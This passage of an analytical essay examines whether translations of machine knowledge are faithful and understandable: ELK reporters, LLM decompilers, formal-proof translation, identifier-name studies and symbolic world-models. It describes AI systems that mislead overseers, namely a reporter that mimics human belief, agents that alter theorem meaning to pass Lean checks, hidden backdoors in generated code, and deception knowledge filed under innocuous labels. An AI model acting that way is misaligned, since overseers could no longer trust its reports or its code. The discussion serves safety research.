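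The two networks have different variables. The predictor's might have one for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Two quite different reporters could connect them:

- The direct translator goes through the predictor's points until it finds the diamond, then picks the human category that contains that point.
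- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions, runs the human's network on them, and reports what a person who saw the video would believe.

Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" in four situations:

| Situation | Predictor's state | Video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
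| A thief takes it in plain view | Nothing | Thief, then empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photo of it over the lens | Nothing | Hands, tape, photo | No | No |
| A machine swaps in a perfect glass copy between two frames | Glass copy | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three situations correctly, and both reporters always give the correct labels too. The labels are therefore equally probable under both, so someone who began by thinking the two reporters equally likely should still think so after a million more examples of the same kinds. If the developers added the fourth situation, the people labelling it would see a diamond and write "yes". Training would then favour the human simulator, which copies their mistake.

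A knowledge base can have the same problem. Suppose a fault changes the stored code in RULE036 from gram-negative to gram-positive. A translator that had learned to write what physicians expect would still print "gramneg", because a sensible rule about *Bacteroides* would contain that value.

Unlike in the vault, people working with MYCIN could write the direct translator themselves, run it on faulty and nonsensical rules as well as sensible ones, and use its output to train or test the model. But some learning programs invent nameless symbols, which raise the same difficulty as the vault.

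### Remedies and their failures

More cameras, more careful labellers or better tools for labellers would help people detect more, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan can still go undetected. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of richer training sets and concluded that none of them solved the problem.

Developers could also change the training objective to favour the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers, for instance by rewarding the simpler or faster reporter. But the predictor's network may be enormous and the human's small, in which case the human simulator could easily be simpler.

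Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a subtler version, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more. When the video always shows a diamond, the human simulator always gives the same answer, even though the correct answer varies. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. If a person watching the video would put the chance of a fake at one in ten, this reporter answers "no" in an arbitrary tenth of the cases. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but do not translate it.

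Another proposal, *ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human*, would force the predictor to work from the reporter's answers alone. A human simulator leaves out what people can't see, so the predictions would be worse and training would favour the direct translator. The proposal assumes that nothing is lost when the predictor's knowledge is put into human categories. That seems doubtful, since "in the vault" doesn't determine which pixels the diamond will occupy. A reporter trained to pass on such details might also encode them in its answers to unimportant questions.

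Later researchers tried ignoring the model's text. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes the search for patterns in a model's internal numbers that indicate the truth even when its output is false. A small classifier, called a probe, turns the pattern into an answer. But if people train the probe on their own labels, it may instead find a pattern that indicates whether a person would say yes.

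Training won't necessarily produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter would emerge. *Article review: discovering latent knowledge* questions the general assumption that a model will exploit every flaw in its reward, since rewards only reinforce whatever computations preceded them. We therefore need to measure how often trained translators go wrong.

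### Decompilers that write better C

Decompilers are a good place to measure this change, because anyone can run the original program and the translation on the same inputs. Older decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays follow handwritten rules and use placeholder types such as `undefined4` and names such as `uVar1` where information is missing. Some language models rewrite this output as clean C, and others work directly from the assembly code. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) defines the two usual scores as the share of outputs that recompile and the share that run and give the expected results on a set of test cases.

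Developers train these models on similar substitutes for accuracy. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) describes two cases. LLM4Decompile learned to predict the original source text piece by piece. SK2Decompile received no reward if its intermediate code failed to compile. If the code compiled, the reward rose with the overlap between its placeholder names and the correct ones. A second phase rewarded variable names similar to the original ones. None of these objectives measures whether the translated function gives the right answer on a new input.

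One example is `decode6`, a function that converts an index into a grid position. It divides the grid into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. On a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the two full bands hold 2 × 6 × 8 = 96 cells, so index 100 falls 4 cells into the last band, which is 4 columns wide. The original function returns column 12, row 6.

SK2Decompile's version uses a single variable for both widths. Once that variable changes from 6 to 4, the function subtracts 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 instead of 96 and returns column 8, row -2, which is not on the grid. The benchmark's ten test cases never reach the last band, so this version passes all of them. It gives the right answer on only 70 of the 100 inputs that Liu and colleagues generated.

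They applied the same method to 291 functions from public code libraries. A program called a fuzzer generated inputs by exploring the original function, and the researchers compared return values and changes to memory:

| Decompiler | Compiles | Matches on all inputs | Compiles but behaves differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra (handwritten) | 75% | 74% | 1% |
| Hex-Rays (handwritten) | 81% | 78% | 3% |
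| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% | 28% |
| SK2Decompile, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 41% | 32% | 9% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 80% | 71% | 9% |
| DeGPT-Qwen, editing Ghidra's output | 74% | 69% | 5% |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 41% | 28% | 13% |

LLM4Decompile is the best of these by the usual measure, but nearly a third of its outputs that compile behave differently from the original, compared with about one in 75 for Ghidra. LLM4Decompile produced matching code for 42 functions where Ghidra failed, while Ghidra did so for 77 where LLM4Decompile failed. The matching rates are upper limits, since testing more inputs might reveal more differences.

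The errors can hide what a reader is looking for. Liu and colleagues decompiled 287 functions with publicly known security flaws and ran the results on inputs that crash the originals. LLM4Decompile produced 183 translations that compiled, and 25 of these no longer crashed. An analyst who read only the translation could conclude that the program was safe. Ghidra's output never lost a crash in this way.

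Liu and colleagues trace many of the differences to invented details. Ghidra and Hex-Rays show an unnamed value at a certain distance into a block of memory, so the reader can see that something is unknown. A model writing ordinary C has to supply a field name and a type that the machine code doesn't contain. Among the library functions, translations with an invented field, type or function call behaved differently 53% of the time, compared with 20% for those without one. Inventions may be more common in harder functions, so this doesn't show that they caused the differences. But DeGPT-Qwen, which edits the older decompiler's text and leaves most of its placeholders alone, stayed close to Ghidra's results.

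The share that compiles also depends heavily on the test. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) reports compile rates of 18.1% for ChatGPT-5.1, 17.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.9% for LLM4Decompile across thousands of C programs. Liu and colleagues inserted each translated function into a prepared test program, which may explain some of the gap. ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are no longer the strongest general-purpose models available.

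### From formal proof to prose

Proofs are harder to test because prose doesn't run. Someone has to read both versions, or build a judge to do it.

*Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025) combines a language model with templates much like MYCIN's. For a step that rewrites the current goal, the template is "By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]", and the model fills the gaps. The model also receives plain-language descriptions of the theorems and definitions the step uses. A second stage condenses the steps into a readable proof.

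One of the researchers checked 1,242 translated steps by hand. With templates and descriptions, 89% were correct and 5% contained false information. Without templates, about 54% were correct, mostly because the model left out necessary information or added irrelevant remarks. The share with false information fell to about 3%, because the sentences were shorter and included less information that could be wrong.

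The 38 proofs averaged about 33 steps, so at an error rate of 5% per step, fewer than one proof in five would be free of false information if the errors were independent. Condensing the steps can also introduce new errors. When the model summarised 17 proofs without following their formal structure, four summaries contained serious inconsistencies or reasoning that wasn't in the original. When it summarised each part of a proof separately and then combined the parts, the researchers found no significant problems of this kind.

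### From prose to formal statements

Translations from prose into Lean need a judge too. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks. It accepted only translations that compiled and that two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

The most successful of the original systems, a GPT-5.2 agent that could search and test its code in Lean, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Three human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. They confirmed 54 as mistranslations and considered the other 13 faithful. In a separate sample of 59 outputs from another system, the automatic verdict matched the majority of reviewers 54 times. The reviewers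 also sometimes disagreed with one another.

Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled more than anything else did, but nearly half of this gain consisted of translations that the judges rejected. An agent can remove an error message by changing the theorem's meaning. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes a system for translating large bodies of mathematics, lists moving part of a conclusion into the assumptions as a common mistake of this kind. For example, "If n is divisible by 6, then n is divisible by 2 and by 3" might become "If n is divisible by 6 and by 3, then n is divisible by 2". The second statement is true and Lean will accept a proof of it, but it leaves out the claim that multiples of 6 are multiples of 3.

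Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own when it had one attempt and no tools. A further review classified 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly assessing its own work, although it could use Lean to test whether two statements were equivalent. The main source of disagreement was now GPT-5.2, the weaker model, and people who rely on a model to check a better model's translations will face the same problem.

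A mistaken translation can also discredit a good proof. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks users' written proofs by translating them into Lean. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs in its user studies to be fully correct, but the system reported an error in 11 of those and marked another four as incomplete. It very rarely passed a bad proof.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, so a reader has both a prose version and a machine-checked one.

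About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers have only the prose. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release and revised fourteen more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two used. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

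A Lean proof doesn't settle whether the prose beside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that

p(x) = x³ - x² - x + 1

is never negative when x is at least -1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorises p(x) as (x - 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 that product is -1, while p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x - 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw the false proof with a note saying "verified in Lean" would have good reason to believe the theorem and no reason to believe the argument.

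They found a similar mismatch in the solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, that OpenAI had released in September. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different series. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

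Lean allows this because it treats all proofs of a statement as equivalent. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) therefore sets separate conditions for translations of Euclid's proofs. A program checks that the formal steps come in the same order as the written ones and that each cited proposition appears before the step that uses it. Experts have to judge whether each step means the same in both versions.

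The harm depends on what a mathematician wants from the manuscripts. If she only wants to know whether a theorem is true, she can read the formal statement and its definitions and ignore the prose. If she wants to follow the argument or reuse a lemma, she will probably turn to the prose, which hasn't been checked. She may also struggle to understand it. Infobae's later report mentions a mathematician who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

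### Letting the model write the program

Developers can avoid the problem by asking the model for a program instead of a translation. *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* proposes that a language model write a readable symbolic system, such as a medical expert system, which then gives the advice. People would examine the program as they might check a proof by a mathematician they don't trust. The program needn't work like the model that wrote it, so nobody has to show that the two are equivalent.

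This gives readers two advantages over a translation. If the model invents a detail, the detail becomes part of the program and affects its results, so tests can reveal it. Readers can also prove claims that hold for every possible input. For example, if the system can recommend only treatments on a fixed list, they can make sure it never recommends homeopathy by reading the list, whereas no number of test questions could rule out a bad answer from the language model itself.

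However, the check depends on how well the reader understands the list, which might contain "arnica 30C", a homeopathic preparation, without the word "homeopathic". The model also writes the names and comments, and nothing forces them to be accurate, so a function called `max_safe_dose` could return twice the safe dose. A careful reader can at least discover this from the code, because the code is what runs, apart from any changes the compiler makes.

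Commenters on the proposal asked whether such programs would work well. One argued that interesting tasks have so many exceptions that an expert system would break down, and that a small trained model would be more reliable than a large set of special rules. The proposal's author replied that the main trouble with older symbolic systems was the labour of building them. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team four years, and language models could do such work cheaply. But they can also produce far more code than anyone can read.

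The author also argued that if no readable program can do a task, researchers will never fully understand a neural network that does it. That may be right, but a translation often has to do much less than give full understanding. Christiano and colleagues wanted a truthful answer to whether the diamond was still there. A reporter could give that answer even if no one had a readable program that could guard the vault.

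The author conceded that the model would have to be trustworthy enough not to hide a back door that reviewers couldn't find. A rule that misbehaves only for one combination of age, weight and blood pressure could look like any other special case, and random tests would probably miss it. Reviewers would have the program's true text but would still have to recognise what was wrong with it.

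## Will readers understand a faithful rendering?

The third premise of the argument for translation is that people can understand the rendering, and testing the printer can't establish that. A printer can correctly produce "The aerobicity of the organism is anaerobic," but a reader who has never studied bacteria will learn nothing from it. Even people who know the subject may have trouble, because the names in the text may suggest things that the symbols don't do, or the text may be too long for anyone to read.

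### Names that promise too much

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned his fellow AI researchers about "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is a name that reminds programmers what a piece of code is for. Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title, explains that wishful mnemonics describe what programmers would like the program to do instead of what it does.

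McDermott's example, which Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), is a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. McDermott thought that this begs the question and may mislead many people, the researcher most of all. He recommended calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Suppose the loop looks like this:

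```
UNDERSTAND(SENTENCE):
    for each WORD in SENTENCE:
        if WORD is in DICTIONARY: add its entry to MEANING
```

After the renaming, it looks like this:

```
G0034(G1):
    for each G2 in G1:
        if G2 is in G3: add its entry to G4
```

The second version shows a loop that looks things up in a table and collects the results. Someone could still argue that this is part of understanding a sentence, but they would have to give reasons, because the name no longer implies it.

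A translation layer can turn a wishful name into a false sentence. If it renders the loop as "the program understands the sentence", the round trip would still succeed, and so would a proof that the printer follows its grammar. The rendering is unfaithful because readers will take it to mean more than the loop does, but only someone who knows what the loop does can tell.

Less grand names can mislead too. According to Paine, McDermott spent three pages on the abuse of "is a", which many knowledge bases use to place things in categories. The feathers rule from the start of this report concludes "it is a bird". A reader takes this to involve wings, a beak and descent from other birds, but in the engine it is a stored number that allows certain other rules to apply. If the only such rule is the one about eggs, the engine can conclude only that the animal lays eggs. A reader who expects it to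 conclude that the animal has a beak is relying on the ordinary meaning of "bird" rather than on the rules.

In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky says that suggestive English names "don't grow back" if you delete them. He applies the same test to people. Someone who believes a physicist's statement that light is waves may have stored little more than `IS-A(LIGHT, WAVES)`, and might not have expected anything different if the physicist had said that light is made of little curvy things. Similarly, a reader can accept every sentence of a rendering without noticing what any of them rules out.

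Mitchell found the habit still common in 2021. IBM claimed on its website that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages", and researchers were naming benchmarks after the skills they hoped to test. She was not surprised that people drew the wrong conclusions from such names.

### The sprinkler network without its names

John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) uses the same test to challenge the belief that logical and probabilistic systems are easy to interpret while neural networks are not. His example is a small Bayesian network often used in introductions to the subject. The season affects whether it rains and whether someone runs the sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery.

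The diagram looks clear, but Wentworth points out that the calculation doesn't depend on the words in it. Suppose the network contains these probabilities, and that the pavement is wet whenever there is rain or the sprinkler is on:

| | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 10% | 60% |
| Rain | 50% | 10% |

If rain and the sprinkler are independent within a season, the pavement stays dry in summer with a probability of .4 × .9 = .36, so it is wet with a probability of 64%. Now replace the names with random strings:

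| | kq1 | kq2 |
|---|---|---|
| vz | 10% | 60% |
| mh | 50% | 10% |

The program calculates exactly as before. In state kq2, whatever depends on vz or mh has a probability of 64%. A person could check this by hand without knowing it was about the weather.

Wentworth adds that the arrows in the sprinkler network could also describe a different situation. The season affects how warm his bedroom is and how much he exercises. Both affect how well he sleeps, which affects how much he gets done the next day. The arrows don't even show which node is rain and which is the sprinkler, since both have the same connections.

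Wentworth anticipates the objection that a network was never supposed to connect its nodes to the world. He replies that this may be true, but interpretability is about connecting a system's internal parts to the world. Neural network researchers, for example, try to find out whether an artificial neuron responds reliably to trees. Wentworth thinks someone who finds a node labelled "tree" in a symbolic system has the same work to do and is no better placed to do it. The label can make things worse, because readers may think the work has already been done.

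### How labels can be earned

A reader can sometimes recover a symbol's label by checking what the symbol responds to. In the MYCIN whose rules conclude G52 from G17, the dictionary still has to match the words that physicians type with the symbols in the rules. Someone who answers the gram stain question with "negative" and sees G17 appear has recovered the label for G17. If the screen shows that the patient probably has *Bacteroides* whenever the engine concludes G52, they can recover that label too. Deleted names are harder to recover for symbols in the middle of the system, which no one types and which never appear on the screen, than for symbols close to its inputs and outputs.

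These checks have to include cases that could show a label is wrong. A node labelled "tree" may respond to every tree in a set of summer photographs because it responds to green. Showing it a bare oak and a green bus would reveal this. Such checks work equally well on a node in a network and an artificial neuron, so they support Wentworth's claim that the symbolic form doesn't come with meanings attached.

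The rules in which a symbol occurs also limit what it can mean. Suppose a knowledge base contains a nameless relation R and these statements:

1. Nothing has R to itself.
2. If x has R to y and y has R to z, then x has R to z.
3. If x does not have R to y and y does not have R to z, then x does not have R to z.

The first two statements fit "is an ancestor of", "is heavier than" and "happened before". The third rules out "is an ancestor of", because you are not an ancestor of Napoleon and Napoleon is not an ancestor of your daughter, but you are an ancestor of hers. "Is heavier than" and "happened before" fit all three statements, though further statements about R might distinguish them.

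The more statements there are, the fewer subjects they fit, so a million statements about cooking are unlikely to fit anything else. But some ambiguities remain no matter how many general laws are added. "After" satisfies all three statements whenever "before" does. Similarly, a program about plane geometry can swap left and right throughout and still prove only true theorems. So someone has to connect at least a few symbols to the world by other means.

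Critics of Wentworth's post also pointed out that readers can see how the parts of a network affect one another even when its nodes have no names. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out inference on a large Bayesian network, they would consider it an important advance even if they couldn't yet name a single node. Anyone who builds the Bayesian network directly knows its structure from the start.

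A reader can follow every step of the stored structure without its names, but can only guess at the steps from the names alone. A translation layer should therefore be able to show both, and should indicate which names someone has checked.

### What programmers do without names

Experiments on programmers give some idea of how much labels help readers. Names make up about a third of the words and symbols in large programs, and about two thirds of the characters. A researcher can replace them all without changing what the program does, which is Wentworth's relabelling applied to ordinary code.

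Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, asked 72 professional C# developers to find errors in 15-line functions. Each developer saw some functions with whole words as names, some with abbreviations and some with single letters. They illustrate the likely effect with a faulty login function. Here is a similar one, which should check that a dose lies between a minimum and a maximum:

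```
f(a, b):
    c = g(a)
    d = h(a)
    return b >= c and b <= c

dose_is_safe(patient, dose):
    lowest  = minimum_dose(patient)
    highest = maximum_dose(patient)
    return dose >= lowest and dose <= lowest
```

Both versions compare the dose with the minimum twice. In the first, a careful reader may notice that the function never uses `d`, but will have to work out what `d` was for. In the second, "dose <= lowest" immediately looks wrong.

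The developers found such errors 19% faster with words than with letters or abbreviations, which did not differ significantly from each other. The abbreviations may have been unusually bad, since the researchers made most of them by deleting the vowels and keeping the first three consonants, which turns "request" into `rqs`. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, warns about abbreviations such as `str` for "start", which a programmer would probably read as "string".

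An effect of 19% is smaller than Wentworth's example might suggest, but the experiment didn't remove every clue. Standard functions and data types kept their names, and each function had a comment at the top. Hofmeister and colleagues also excluded participants who failed to find an error within three attempts, so if good names help people find errors they would otherwise miss, the 19% doesn't include that benefit. On the other hand, participants could see only seven lines at a time and had to remember the rest, which may have made memorable names more useful than they would be on an ordinary screen.

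*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) found a similar effect among 88 Java developers, who were about 14% faster with longer, more descriptive names. Only the experienced developers benefited, perhaps because a name helps by reminding readers of something they already know. If so, a rendering full of precise medical terms would help a microbiologist more than a patient.

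Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues (2017), however, found no significant effect. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, they gave people versions of the same functions with different variable names and found no significant difference in their ability to modify the code. They also found that programmers associate certain letters with certain meanings. Programmers often use `i` to count the passes through a loop, for instance, so readers expect it to mean that. Hofmeister and colleagues assigned letters in alphabetical order to avoid these associations, so their letters are more like the names a decompiler makes up.

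### Misleading names in production code

Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to work out what six functions from popular Java libraries were for. They replaced every function's name with `xxx`. In the control condition, developers saw all the original variable names. In the other condition, developers saw only letters at first, and the researchers then restored the names in two stages. Each stage could last up to ten minutes.

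One of the functions, in simplified notation and without its names, is:

```
xxx(a, b, c):
    d = max(b, 0)
    e = min(length of a, c) - 1
    while e > d:
        swap a[d] and a[e]
        d = d + 1
        e = e - 1
```

A patient reader can work out what the function does by trying an example. Let `a` be the list P, Q, R, S, T, with positions numbered from 0, and let `b` be 1 and `c` be 4. Then `d` starts at 1 and `e` at 3. The function swaps Q and S, then `d` and `e` both become 2 and the loop stops. The result is P, S, R, Q, T, so the function reverses part of a list. The reader can learn this from the steps without descriptive names, but can't learn from them why anyone would want the list reversed.

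The original names made a significant difference for three of the six functions. The names of parameters, which are the values a function receives from outside, mattered more than the names of variables inside it. For the other three functions, developers who saw the original names had no significant advantage over those who began with letters in place of names. Avidan and Feitelson attribute this to poor and sometimes misleading names, which they call "disturbingly common".

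The experiment was small, with about four people in each condition for most of the functions. At that size, the difference is significant only if almost everyone with the names is faster than almost everyone without them, so a useful name could easily have shown no significant effect. The comparison also understates what names contribute, because developers who couldn't understand the letters got some of the names back while they were still being timed. The evidence that misleading names can hinder readers comes from both the statistics and how the developers worked on particular functions.

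This is fairly close to a comparison between source code and a decompiler's output. The readable version is what programmers wrote, and the other version has the same steps without the names they chose. Decompilers usually lose more than names, since data types and the original loop structure may also be missing. Real decompiled code is therefore probably harder to understand than the lettered functions in Avidan and Feitelson's study.

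A language model can supply the missing names, but it may guess wrong, whereas a decompiler's `uVar1` at least shows that the name is unknown. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021) quotes researchers who watched developers repair faulty code. Developers given abbreviated names worked more methodically, looked at more of the surrounding code, and seldom expanded the abbreviations. Uninformative names may make readers careful, and a plausible wrong name may lead them to stop checking. A translator could reduce this risk by marking the names it has guessed, for instance with a question mark.

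People also disagree about which names are good. Avidan and Feitelson cite an earlier study by Furnas and colleagues, who asked people to choose words for objects in several fields. In every case, the probability that two people preferred the same word was below .2. So when a program learns a new symbol, there is usually no single correct name for the translator to find. Even a competent labeller will probably choose a word that most readers would not have.

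All these experiments tested programmers reading short pieces of code, so they don't show how well a physician understands MYCIN's English or a loan applicant understands a printed rule.

### Following the steps and knowing the subject

Finding an error quickly, modifying a function and explaining its purpose are different tasks, and each experiment measured one of them. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) uses the experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues as its example and notes that the researchers could have measured comprehension in other ways. So whether people can understand a rendering depends partly on what they need to do with it.

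The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton uses the term simulatability for a demanding kind of understanding, in which a person who has the input and the model can work through every calculation behind the output in a reasonable time. Rudin's three-rule model for predicting rearrest easily meets this standard, because a reader could apply it to a new case in a few seconds.

A rendering can fail this test even if each sentence in it is easy to understand. MYCIN's English rendering fails because it leaves out the threshold and the multiplication.

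A physician can also simulate a rule without knowing what it is about. Given the rule in G-numbers, with the threshold and the arithmetic, she can calculate exactly how strongly it supports G52. But she can't judge whether the rule is good medicine, because she can't tell that it is about bacteria. Relabelling a system doesn't change how simulatable it is, so simulatability can't be all that people want from transparency. The physician needs the steps to predict what MYCIN will do and the names to compare the rule with what she knows.

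Size affects these two needs differently. The quality of a name depends little on how many other names there are, but simulating a system takes longer with every rule that could affect the answer. Reading Cyc's about 30 million statements once, at five seconds each, would take one person about 21 working years, so no one could simulate Cyc in that sense, however well Cycorp translated it.

People rarely need to simulate a whole system, though. An applicant refused a loan may be able to follow the four or five rules the lender's program applied to her, if the program kept a trace. Premise 3 can therefore be true of single decisions even when it is false of the system that made them. What counts as a reasonable time also varies, since a physician may have two minutes during a consultation and an auditor may have six months.

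### A million nonsense names

A reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with its main point but thought its title went too far because it ignored the size of the models. Suppose a neural network needs N unlabelled numbers to solve a problem and a probabilistic program needs M. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the program is still a thousand times smaller, but nobody can interpret either.

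In November 2024 the same critic argued about this online with someone who hoped to write programs that build intelligible models of the world. The critic expected those models to be inscrutable too, though less so than neural networks. The other person accepted the individual statements in Wentworth's post but rejected its conclusion that neural networks are no harder to interpret than the alternatives.

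The opponent's example was addition on a clock face. Researchers have found neural networks that do this by using waves, and even a correct account of that method is harder to follow than ordinary arithmetic. In Python, a method of that general kind might look like this:

```
def f(a, b):
    angle = 2*pi*(a + b)/12
    return max(range(12), key=lambda c: cos(angle - 2*pi*c/12))
```

Each hour corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees. For 9 and 5, the total is 14 × 30 = 420 degrees, which points in the same direction as 60 degrees, and the function returns 2. A programmer would normally write

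```
def f(a, b):
    return (a + b) % 12
```

which also gives 2. The two functions agree for all whole numbers of a reasonable size, and the second is much easier to read.

The critic answered that the clock example was unrepresentative because the short version contains no unlabelled parts. He proposed a more realistic comparison between two image classifiers, a neural network with 100 million numerical weights and a Python program with five million lines and a million nonsense names. He thought the Python would be easier to understand, but not by much.

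His opponent replied that Python consists of separate, exact instructions, so people can prove things about it more easily than about a neural network. He also suggested that software could search for ways to make a program's structure easier to understand without changing its behaviour. Replacing the wave method with the short one would be one such change.

The critic thought such changes would make the program less inscrutable, but still hard to understand. People can recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object, and a program that does the same has to store what they look like. Simplification might remove a lot of clutter from the five million lines, but it can't remove that information. The critic also doubted that proofs would help much, because the real world isn't part of the formal system used to write them.

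Whether proofs would help depends on how precisely the claim can be stated. Someone who knew none of the program's internal names could still state precisely that it always returns a category from the approved list, or that making one pixel slightly darker never changes its answer for a given photograph. Proving such a claim might take a lot of work. At the 21 lines of proof per line of C that seL4 needed, five million lines of code would require about 105 million lines of proof. "The program never mistakes a child for a road sign" can't be stated as precisely, because nobody has a formal definition of which arrangements of pixels show a child.

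Simplification has a similar limit. It can reduce the wave method to `(a + b) % 12`, but it can't establish whether the numbers are hours or months. If the million names stand for things in the photographs, people still have to find out what each one responds to. At a minute per name, one person would need about eight years, and a minute is very little time to work out a label. A defender of the Python can reply that only some of the names matter for a given purpose, and that the discrete structure lets people find every line that uses them.

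So both were partly right. The Python gives readers tools that the weights don't. These tools may be enough to answer particular questions, but they don't make five million lines understandable as a whole.

### A model of the world as a codebase

A 2025 proposal tries to solve the problem of size by organising the text. It aims for a symbolic world-model, a store of knowledge about how things work that is detailed enough to help with very hard scientific problems. According to the proposal, understanding this model would be about as difficult as learning a vast software project and a new branch of physics, which is a great deal of work but of a kind people know how to do.

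The hope that readers will understand a faithful rendering rests on its structure. Programmers can repair a large software project without reading all of it, because its parts are arranged in a hierarchy. Someone who wants to change how a shop calculates postage opens the directory for orders, then the one for delivery, and ignores the rest. If a world-model were organised the same way, readers could go directly to the part they needed.

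One critic inferred from a theorem Shane Legg published in 2006 that a powerful world-model would be hard to interpret. Here, the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. A billion digits of pi look irregular but have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. Legg proved, roughly, that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex, so powerful general predictors can't all be short.

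The proposal's defender replied that a complex system can still be well organised. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, yet people use it every day because they can find the article they want and ignore the others. Others have made a similar point about the programs behind computer games and animated films. Nobody understands every part of such a program, but a team can divide the work.

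That answers the theorem, which sets a minimum size but doesn't restrict the arrangement. However, a reader may not be able to ignore the other parts safely. In Cyc, the statement that birds normally fly might be in a section on birds, while an exception for birds with oil on their feathers might be in a section on pollution. A reader who opened only the first section would understand it correctly and still make a wrong prediction. To prevent this, the system would have to show, beside each statement, everything elsewhere that could override it, and in a tightly connected store that list might be long.

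The critic also objected that companies can buy more computing power much faster than they can find people to interpret what it produces, so systems that nobody has to interpret will improve faster. The defender wanted to automate everything except the final reading, and thought that translating the learned structure into a programming language would take about the same effort whatever the model's size. The critic doubted that anyone could automate so much without first building an AI system that could do most research on its own. He thought such a system could work on the safety problems directly.

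Automation would also raise the question of labels again. A software project is easy to navigate because the people who built it named its directories, but a program would have to name the sections of a learned world-model. Suppose it puts most of the model's information about deceiving people into a section called "conversation timing". The translation of every statement in that section might be accurate, but an auditor who looked under "persuasion" would find nothing alarming.

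The developers could test the organisation by asking people to find 100 facts they know are in the model, using only the names. If people found 95 of them, the names would be good enough for ordinary searches. The test would be much weaker evidence that people could find knowledge they don't expect the model to have, since they wouldn't know what to look for.

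## Does a faithful translation tell the reader why?

A physician can understand every step and term in a rule and still want to know why it makes medical sense. If the translation describes only the rule, she has to look for the reason elsewhere. Researchers at MIT ran into this problem in the late 1970s with a program that advised physicians on digitalis, a drug for heart failure and irregular heartbeats.

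### Explanations that always matched the code

Digitalis is hard to dose because a toxic dose is only about twice an effective one, compared with about 20 times for aspirin. *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) cites studies in which as many as 20% of hospital patients on digitalis showed signs of poisoning, and as many as 30% of those patients died. Some signs of poisoning look like the effects of too little digitalis, so a physician may give more of the drug when she should stop it.

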